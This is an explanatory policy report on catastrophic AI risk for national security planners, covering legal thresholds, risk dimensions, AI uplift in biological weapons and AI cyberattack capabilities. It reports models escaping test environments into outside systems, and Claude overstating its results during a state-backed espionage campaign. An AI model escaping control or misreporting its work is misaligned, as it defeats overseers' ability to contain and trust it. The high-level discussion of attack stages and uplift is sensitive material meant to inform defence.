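# Catastrophic AI risk and national security: which dimensions of AI safety matter most, and how to set priorities among them

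## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and which dimensions of AI safety shape it?

A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes, or helps people to cause, an event so severe that even a national government cannot manage it at first. Analysts' examples include an epidemic from a pathogen engineered with an AI model's help, a financial collapse set off by automated trading, and an exchange of fire that begins with an error in an AI-assisted command system. All three remain hypothetical, but governments have begun to plan for events on this scale. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The resulting study by the research organisation RAND (2024) covers six threats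 and hazards, including AI and asteroids. In November 2023, 28 countries at a summit in the United Kingdom signed the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed that AI could do "catastrophic" harm.

"Catastrophic" has no single agreed meaning. The definition a planner chooses determines which events count, and therefore which agencies, budgets and laws are involved.

### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

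A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. A risk combines the likelihood that a hazard does harm with the severity of that harm. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that quantitative work usually defines risk this way, and that the method works less well for unprecedented events because the data are scarce or unreliable. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the expected loss. A 1% yearly chance of an event that would kill 10,000 people and a 10% yearly chance of one that would kill 1,000 both come to 100 expected deaths a year. But severity also needs its own scale, because the hospitals and emergency services of a large region might cope with the smaller event and be overwhelmed by the larger one.

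Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers define a catastrophe in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They sort events by who has to respond. An emergency requires local crisis managers, and a disaster requires regional ones. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state at once and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

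Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, gives an idea of the upper steps of the CNAS scale. It looks like a catastrophe on that scale, partly because of mismanagement. In the US, local authorities respond to disasters first because they are close and know the area, and state and federal agencies step in when local capacity runs out. *Beyond Katrina*, by Howitt and Leonard, describes how this model failed during the storm. It distinguishes "routine" emergencies, which can be very severe but which agencies have planned and trained for, from crises, in which something new makes the plans inadequate or even harmful. The new element can be an unfamiliar threat, a familiar one at unprecedented scale, or a combination that nobody has faced before. Katrina was a crisis mainly because of its scale and its mixture of problems, above all the failure of the levees in New Orleans. According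 to Howitt and Leonard, senior officials often had the information they needed but failed to work out what would follow from it.

The scale is therefore relative to a country's capacity to respond. One country may handle as a disaster what would be a catastrophe for a poorer neighbour, and a government can move an event down a class by preparing for it. Similarly, the International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a study of hazards that can grow into global or existential catastrophes, includes the bypassing of established response and recovery capacity among their features. This is a sensible measure for planners, whose job is to improve the response, but it makes forecasts harder to compare because a hazard's severity then depends on the competence of the government responding to it.

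### Where the law draws the line

Legislators need a line that a court can apply, and they have drawn it with numbers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

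- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

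New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same figures and three kinds of incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that brought it closer to California's law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's published text, a loss in equity value does not count as property damage.

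Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model, with no human supervision, attacks a regional hospital group's network. Seventy people die or are seriously injured, the damage comes to $300 million, and the region's own agencies restore service within a week. On the CNAS scale this is a disaster, because regional responders coped. Under the enacted laws of California and New York, it is the kind of harm that "catastrophic risk" refers to, because more than 50 people died or were seriously injured. It would not have qualified under an earlier draft of SB 53, which set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a criminal had directed the agent from start to finish, the attack would no longer count as the second kind of incident and would probably fall outside both laws, however many people died.

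Conversely, two of the main examples in *Catalyzing Crisis* fit the statutory definitions poorly: a financial meltdown set off by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons that begins in an AI-enabled command system. A market crash need not involve a weapon, a crime or an escape from control, and New York's definition excludes fallen share prices. A military command system may come under the exception for lawful federal activity. The gap exists because these laws regulate the companies that build models, but a planner who used the statutory list to set priorities would miss two large hazards. Expert surveys also need careful reading, because the percentages that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives for the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" from 24 risks depend on where that study set its threshold.

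The state thresholds have no federal counterpart yet. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November 2026, describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress for mandatory audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, none of which has become law. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026 that, if adopted, would let the state order a model's emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 53 provides for a yearly review, from January 2027, of its definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but not of the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

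### The four dimensions

A threshold defines which events count as catastrophic but not how AI would cause one. To address that, Drexel and Withers sorted earlier research from several fields into four dimensions of AI safety.

| Dimension | Question | Some of its issues, in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | What dangers arise from the things AI newly makes possible? | Abilities that could do serious harm; abilities that appear as models grow, without anyone having designed them; abilities that lie unnoticed in a model until someone finds them |
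| Technical safety challenges | How can technical failures in AI systems make a risk worse? | A system pursues something its makers did not intend (misalignment); operators cannot readily stop or correct it (loss of control); it fails in unfamiliar conditions (poor robustness) |
| Integrating AI into complex systems | How can AI disrupt the high-risk systems that people build it into? | Staff accept the machine's output against other evidence (automation bias); their own skills fade; a failure spreads before people can intervene (tight coupling) |
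| Conditions of AI development | How do the circumstances in which people build AI affect its safety? | Companies and states race one another; developers have weak safety cultures; too little money goes to safety research |

A dimension is a group of causes, a hazard is an outcome, and one hazard can have causes in several dimensions. For example, a developer under pressure from a rival might cut its testing short and miss a fault in how the model handles unusual readings. If a utility then connects the model to its grid controls and operators learn to trust it, an unusual reading could lead to a power failure across several states. That failure would have causes in three of the four dimensions. The same hurried testing could instead miss the model's ability to help with a biological weapon, and so contribute to a different hazard. Drexel and Withers expect the issues in their table to lead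 to catastrophe mostly in combination.

Later researchers have separated causes from outcomes in a similar way, using different terms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from initial hazard to harm for six risks, including cyber offence and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Its "dimensions" are descriptive properties, such as whether anyone intended the harm and how far it reaches, not causes in the CNAS sense.

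The distinction between hazards and their causes matters when setting priorities. A list that includes both "biological attack" and "dangerous new capabilities" double-counts part of the same danger. Spending on a cause can reduce several hazards at once, while protection against a hazard works whatever its cause. For example, a stock of protective masks helps against both an engineered pathogen and an ordinary influenza pandemic. The summary of *Catalyzing Crisis* lists the four dimensions without ranking them.

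### Should catastrophic and existential risk stay apart?

Drexel and Withers want officials, companies and journalists to stop using "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. Existential risk, which experts sharply disagree about, draws most of the attention. Existing AI harms, such as discrimination, draw much of the rest, so catastrophic risks get overlooked. They also argue that catastrophic risks are less speculative than existential ones because the capabilities behind them are closer to development. Many of these risks are variants of dangers that Washington already ranks high, including nuclear escalation and biological attack. According to the CNAS press release (2024), catastrophic risks are also more likely than existential ones.

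That last point is probably right. An event that overwhelmed every state would also overwhelm any one of them, so events that are at least catastrophic cannot be less likely than existential ones. But priority also depends on magnitude. An event that is a hundred times less likely but would kill a thousand times as many people has ten times the expected deaths. The practical argument is stronger, because agencies with staff and experience already prepare for biological attacks and can start on AI-assisted ones without first settling a dispute about extinction.

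Kasirzadeh objects that the dispute and the ordinary harms may be connected. She calls the usual view of existential risk, which she finds in the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, "decisive". In this view, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people, leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Ord's definition excludes a mere combination of events whose total effect is bad. Kasirzadeh contrasts this view with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which familiar, less severe disruptions, such as misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and economic or political instability, build up over a long period. They weaken society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate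 irreversibly.

A shock overwhelms a society when it imposes a greater load than the society has the capacity to handle. On the decisive account, an AI system causes an enormous shock. On the accumulative account, years of lesser harm reduce the society's capacity to respond, until it is overwhelmed by a shock it would once have survived. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) makes a related argument about structural risk. It argues that rapid adoption of AI across social, political and economic life can create system-wide dangers that people would miss if they looked only for malfunctions and attackers.

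Drexel and Withers accept part of this. They write that AI tools can degrade public information and so weaken a state's ability to cope, a fall in C that makes catastrophes both more likely and worse. The two classes of risk therefore differ in their outcomes but can have the same causes. The state laws, by contrast, leave out accumulation because they count only harm from a single incident.

The accumulative hypothesis, however, is so far a weak guide to spending. Kasirzadeh lists considerations that might help determine the critical threshold but leaves that task to other work. Until the threshold is known, nobody can tell how close a society is to it or which harms to reduce first, and almost any harm can be said to contribute. The hypothesis is most useful to planners as a reason to monitor the country's own capacity to respond, as well as the threats.

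### What a planner can do

A national security planner decides on budgets, intelligence collection, rules, stockpiles, exercises and diplomacy, rather than choosing directly between theories of risk. Each of these decisions acts at a different point between cause and harm.

Stockpiles and other reserves are used only after a hazard has struck, and they are hard to defend in a budget because they sit unused most of the time. Howitt and Leonard observe that some people regard strategic reserves as waste, and that no single locality or state could afford to hold enough for a large disaster that might never happen there. They propose settling in advance what each level of government will supply, so that some of what would have been new in a crisis becomes routine. Exercises serve the same purpose at lower cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes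 an exercise the institute ran in Washington on 8 April 2025, in which participants worked through crisis scenarios about AI and future conflict.

Rules act earlier, on developers, and some also provide governments with intelligence by requiring incident reports. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer knows or has reason to believe that one has occurred. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers can report only what they have noticed. In July 2026, CNAS (2026) examined an incident in which models from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the evidence then available, OpenAI did not know until roughly a week later,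 when Hugging Face described the incident publicly. A government that relies on developers' reports would have learned of it no sooner, so it needs its own sources, such as independent testers or intelligence officers with the technical training to follow such events.

Diplomacy addresses causes and accidents that domestic law can't reach. Drexel and Withers recommend building on existing American efforts to promote norms for autonomous weapons and for AI in nuclear command. They also want the government to plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad, and they consider China an especially likely origin.

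### A judgement from 2024

How much of this a planner should do now depends on how far AI has already changed the danger. In June 2024, Drexel and Withers judged that existing AI systems had made little obvious direct difference to catastrophic risks in any single domain. They saw this as a reason for calm and an opportunity to steer the technology, since people had only begun to build it into high-risk systems. They also warned that some serious risks might come soon. Their judgement does not rule out a combined effect across several domains.

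The evidence since 2024 is mixed. At a workshop on AI and cyber risk that the Federation of American Scientists described in January 2026, participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental, not transformative. Criminals and state-backed groups still relied on phishing, stolen credentials and known software flaws because these methods kept working. Participants also thought that advances in AI reasoning and tool use were widening what attackers could technically do (FAS, 2026). The Hugging Face incident followed six months later, and CNAS read it as a sign that capabilities were growing faster than developers' ability to control them. In November, the announcement of California's recommendations referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Such an escape is not in itself a catastrophe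 on the CNAS scale. But there are now actual cases of loss of control, one of the items in the 2024 table, so planners can no longer rely on the 2024 judgement without checking it domain by domain.

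## How much does AI add to the danger of biological and chemical weapons?

Biology is a sensible place to begin checking the 2024 judgement, because an engineered pandemic could kill more people than almost any other hazard a planner has to consider, and because researchers have run a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work. The trial found no significant effect. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, have both decided that some of their models need special safeguards against helping to make biological or chemical weapons. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the trial measured what beginners achieved in the laboratory in mid-2025, while the companies had to decide what to assume about models they were about to release.

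### From intent to mass casualties

An attacker who wants to kill many people with a pathogen or a poison still has to know what to make, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it so that it reaches many people. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If each of the five chances were 30%, the overall chance would be about 0.24%.

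AI's help matters most at the stages where people usually fail. If AI doubled one of those 30% chances, the overall chance would double. If it raised the chance at an easy stage from 90% to 100%, the overall chance would rise by only a ninth. AI can most readily supply knowledge. It may also help with laboratory skill, by explaining why an experiment failed, and with planning production and release. It can help less with getting materials, because a supplier can refuse to sell them.

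General chatbots run on large language models, which learn from text and answer in ordinary language, so novices can use them. Biological design tools learn from biological data. They produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text, as a biosecurity specialist explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Turning such a sequence into a working organism still takes expertise. A chatbot could therefore enable more people to attempt an attack, while a design tool could let a skilled team make something more dangerous than it could have designed alone.

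Design tools are advancing quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, announced in August that AI had helped compose complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. They do not infect people. The article notes that a relatively lightweight model tuned on biological data can do this kind of work, so a dangerous design tool could easily fall below the computing threshold in California's law.

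There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out. For now the danger comes from people, and the evidence is about how much AI helps them.

### What 153 novices achieved

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for the study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind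 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, compared with four of the 77 with AI. The researchers had expected much higher rates, as had the subject experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
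|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The observed ratio is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. The trial is strong evidence against the forecast that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would finish, but it does not rule out the ratio that the forecasters expected. Its clearest finding is that the work was harder than they had thought, with or without AI.

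Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size, at the success rate they saw, had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably have detected a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This estimate deserves less weight than the main measure because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and the researchers added the analysis after the fact. Nor should a planner multiply 1.42 across successive stages, since the same model estimated an uplift of 1.32 times for the three core tasks as a whole.

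The AI group did get further. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells about six days sooner. This is consistent with AI helping people to start and keep going, even though it did not help more of them finish in eight weeks.

The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and did not combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person with a year to practise might get more out of the same models.

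No public trial of hands-on laboratory work appears to have tested 2026 models yet, partly because companies release new models faster than trials can be prepared and run. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the team behind an earlier trial wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year to prepare. Companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The essay proposes a trial about every six months, which would cost little compared with national security budgets.

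AI has helped novices much more in desk-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The AI users were about four times as accurate. Either laboratory work requires something that AI cannot teach, or the novices in the laboratory did not get the answers that the models could have given.

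### Is laboratory skill still the bottleneck?

Sceptics favour the first explanation. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn from practice and teachers, such as recognising healthy cells or keeping a sample clean. If most attempts fail for lack of these skills, a novice with better information would probably still fail. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn this work better by watching than by reading.

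But other results of the trial fit this view poorly. Cell culture was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet 55% of the people without AI succeeded at it. Five of them finished all three core tasks without a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on would-be attackers' inexperience. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and their argument draws on its staff's years of laboratory experience, so it is informed opinion more than measurement.

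The trial's own records provide better evidence. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and researchers from RAND reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks, looking at a planning step that required no manual skill. The original scoring suggested that 56 people had passed this step, of whom 12 (21%) went on to complete the task. The reanalysis found that only 29 people had used a workable plan, which would put the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

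The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who planned well may also have done the lab work more carefully. Answering correctly in a re-run also doesn't show that a model would help someone in a laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the sceptics' best evidence. If poor advice caused part of the failure, that part of the barrier shrinks as models improve.

Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals, and the work does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous. A lack of tacit skill probably still stops most novices, but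 planners should treat this barrier as falling, though nobody has measured how fast.

### What the developers concluded

OpenAI's safety rules class a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known threat. The company first applied the label in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. The label alone is therefore not proof that a model provides dangerous help.

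Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. In 2026 it judged that its models had reached the first but not the second. Part of its evidence is a paper exercise in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model called Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plan was not fully viable. The effect is sizeable, and it appeared among experts, whom the Massachusetts trial did not study. But the exercise tested planning, the stage where AI helps most easily.

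No outside group has published a laboratory trial that confirms either company's judgement. The closest study is by Hong and colleagues, whose participants used both companies' models. It does not clearly support the claim that AI seriously helps novices, at least for the models of 2025. It is also not fully independent, because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although the funders had no authority over the design. A government that wants to know whether Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has been crossed would have to commission a trial itself.

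### How large could the harm be?

Past events differ by a factor of millions.

| Event | Does the agent spread between people? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–20 | Yes | Around 50 million; estimates vary widely |
| COVID-19, 2020 and 2021 | Yes | About 15 million, by the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths |
| Industrial gas leak in Bhopal, India, 1984 | No | Several thousand at least |
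| Nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | No | 14 |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | No | 5 |

The Tokyo attackers belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with money and trained scientists. The cult had also tried to use biological agents, with no confirmed deaths. This gives the sceptics some support, since even a well-funded group failed at the steps that come after learning how to make a weapon. But the history of such terrorism is short, and every case predates capable AI.

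The difference between the top and the bottom of the table comes from transmission. A chemical agent harms the people it reaches and then disperses, so an attacker who wants twice as many victims needs roughly twice as much of it, or a more crowded place. An infection can spread from each victim to others. If ten people catch it and each patient infects two more, the twentieth round of infection alone adds about ten million cases (10 × 2^20). If precautions reduce the average from two to 0.8, the outbreak ends after about 50 cases in total. Anthrax and toxins do not normally spread from person to person, so for this purpose they belong with chemical weapons.

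On the scale in *Catalyzing Crisis*, a chemical attack could be a disaster and in the worst case a catastrophe for one country, while a transmissible agent could be a catastrophe for many countries at once. Natural pandemics are only a rough guide to the effects of a deliberate release, because most pathogens do not spread like the 1918 influenza. An engineered pathogen might not spread at all, or it might be worse.

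A made-up example shows how magnitude and uplift combine. Suppose the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic killing ten million people is 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplied the whole chance by 1.4, it would add 400 expected deaths a year. If AI helped only novices, and they accounted for a tenth of the danger, it would add 40. The result therefore depends as much on the novices' share of the danger as on the 1.4, and nobody knows that share. There is also no public trial of experts using AI in the laboratory, which would be harder to run but may well matter more.

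### What reduces the danger, and at what cost?

FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, so reducing any one of the three lowers the risk. Safeguards on AI models reduce the threat by withholding help from attackers. Checks on the sale of synthetic DNA close a vulnerability. Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments limit the consequences.

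Policy has moved furthest on screening DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This used to be voluntary in the United States. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

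Its main weakness is that it does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, so a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close this gap, and they have unusual support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing the open letter announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

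How well screening works in practice is less clear. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) reports that the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of them to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It is unclear from these targets how many providers meet them today. The government's own testing depends on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose new duties are subject to available funding. Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, doubt that NIST will have enough money for the work and note that synthetic DNA is only one of several routes to a dangerous pathogen. Sequences created with design tools may also not resemble anything on a screening list, and NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed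 sequences too.

Safeguards on models include training them to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that block such exchanges. METR estimates in its essay that recent filters took teams of engineers months to build, and recommends that companies develop them before a trial shows they are urgently needed. Using filters early also gives developers time to make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but not after it has published the model's weights for anyone to download and alter.

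Surveillance and medical countermeasures cost more, but they also protect against natural outbreaks. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, a reprint of the official announcement. The lab will begin with early detection and the faster development of vaccines and treatments. Much of the companies' share consists of computing and model credits, which the lab can't spend on freezers or clinical trials. The lab has no results yet. The case for early detection is that cases multiply with each round of transmission. In the example above, detecting the outbreak five rounds sooner would mean facing about one thirty-second as many new cases.

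Chemical weapons need different measures, because DNA screening does nothing against them and a vaccine programme does almost nothing. Governments rely on controls over the chemicals used to make them, on detectors, and on hospitals with antidotes and decontamination equipment. These measures are worth maintaining, but the case for new spending because of AI is weaker than for biological weapons, since the potential toll is much smaller and the public trials have concentrated on biology.

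For a planner with a limited budget, extending the screening of DNA orders to every supplier looks like the best first step against biological weapons. The rules and draft legislation already exist, most of the industry's leading firms want them, and screening works at a stage where AI helps an attacker comparatively little. However, it would be a poor substitute for disease surveillance, because it does nothing about a pathogen that is already spreading.

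## How much does AI add to the danger of cyberattack?

Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI agents to attack banks, companies and governments, whereas there is little sign that AI has yet helped anyone cause the enormous harm possible with biological weapons. But no known cyberattack, with or without AI, has killed people in large numbers, so the question for planners is whether faster and more frequent attacks could produce an event much larger than any so far.

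### Cost, speed and scale

An intruder has to find a weakness in a network, use it to get in, reach the systems that matter, and then steal or break something. Skilled people used to do most of this by hand, so they chose targets that were worth their time. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt pays when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. A 1% chance of $50,000 is worth $500, which would justify running an AI agent for $200 but not hiring a team for $10,000. AI can therefore make small organisations worth attacking even if it never succeeds where a skilled person would have failed. It also lets one operator run many attempts at once and gives defenders less time to react to each one.

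Defenders can use the same skills, because looking for a flaw is the same work whoever does it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent two weeks using frontier models to search its own research platform for faults, and found and fixed several real ones. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to read their own code, and a software company can repair a flaw for all its customers with one update. But finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they also fix them faster, and an attacker needs only one customer who has not installed the update.

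### What the tests measure

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the range in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that this version was also the first model to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

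AISI also tracks the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, so at the faster rate a model released a year later would manage about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview appeared roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed every task rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt.

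There were only six such tasks, and AISI had few timings of real experts doing them, so the exact doubling time is very uncertain. The general pace is better supported. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for comparison and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

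However, nobody was defending the two ranges. The models started with access to the network, and the tests did not penalize them for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route to the goal. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took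 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result has more caveats than the headlines suggested. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's standard protections. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching. However, a larger budget or a human helper might have improved the models' performance, and AISI describes its findings as a lower bound.

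Security staff may matter more than these tests imply. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Although it was much better at breaking in than GPT-5.6 Sol, it was hardly better at hiding, scoring 52% for evasion against the older model's 51%. If the same is true on real networks, an alert team that can respond within hours could still catch an attack.

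### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety rules. As *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) paraphrases the rules, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened systems without a person guiding each step, or plan and carry out an attack on a protected target given only a goal.

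OpenAI delayed public access and strengthened its internal containment before the release, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). The company says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users need separate vetting for its cyber functions, UNIAN reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

This label has firmer outside support than the companies' biological ones. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says that both models' behaviour on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Irregular's results fit the first half of the definition less well, though much depends on what counts as "hardened". AISI's network was better protected than many real ones but still had weaknesses, while Irregular's toughest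 targets apparently had none that the model could use. AISI's network is more relevant to planners, because few hospitals or water companies are protected nearly as well as Irregular's toughest targets.

### From tests to real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have found login details that did not work. These figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, so they are better evidence that a capable group found an AI agent useful than of exactly how much the agent did.

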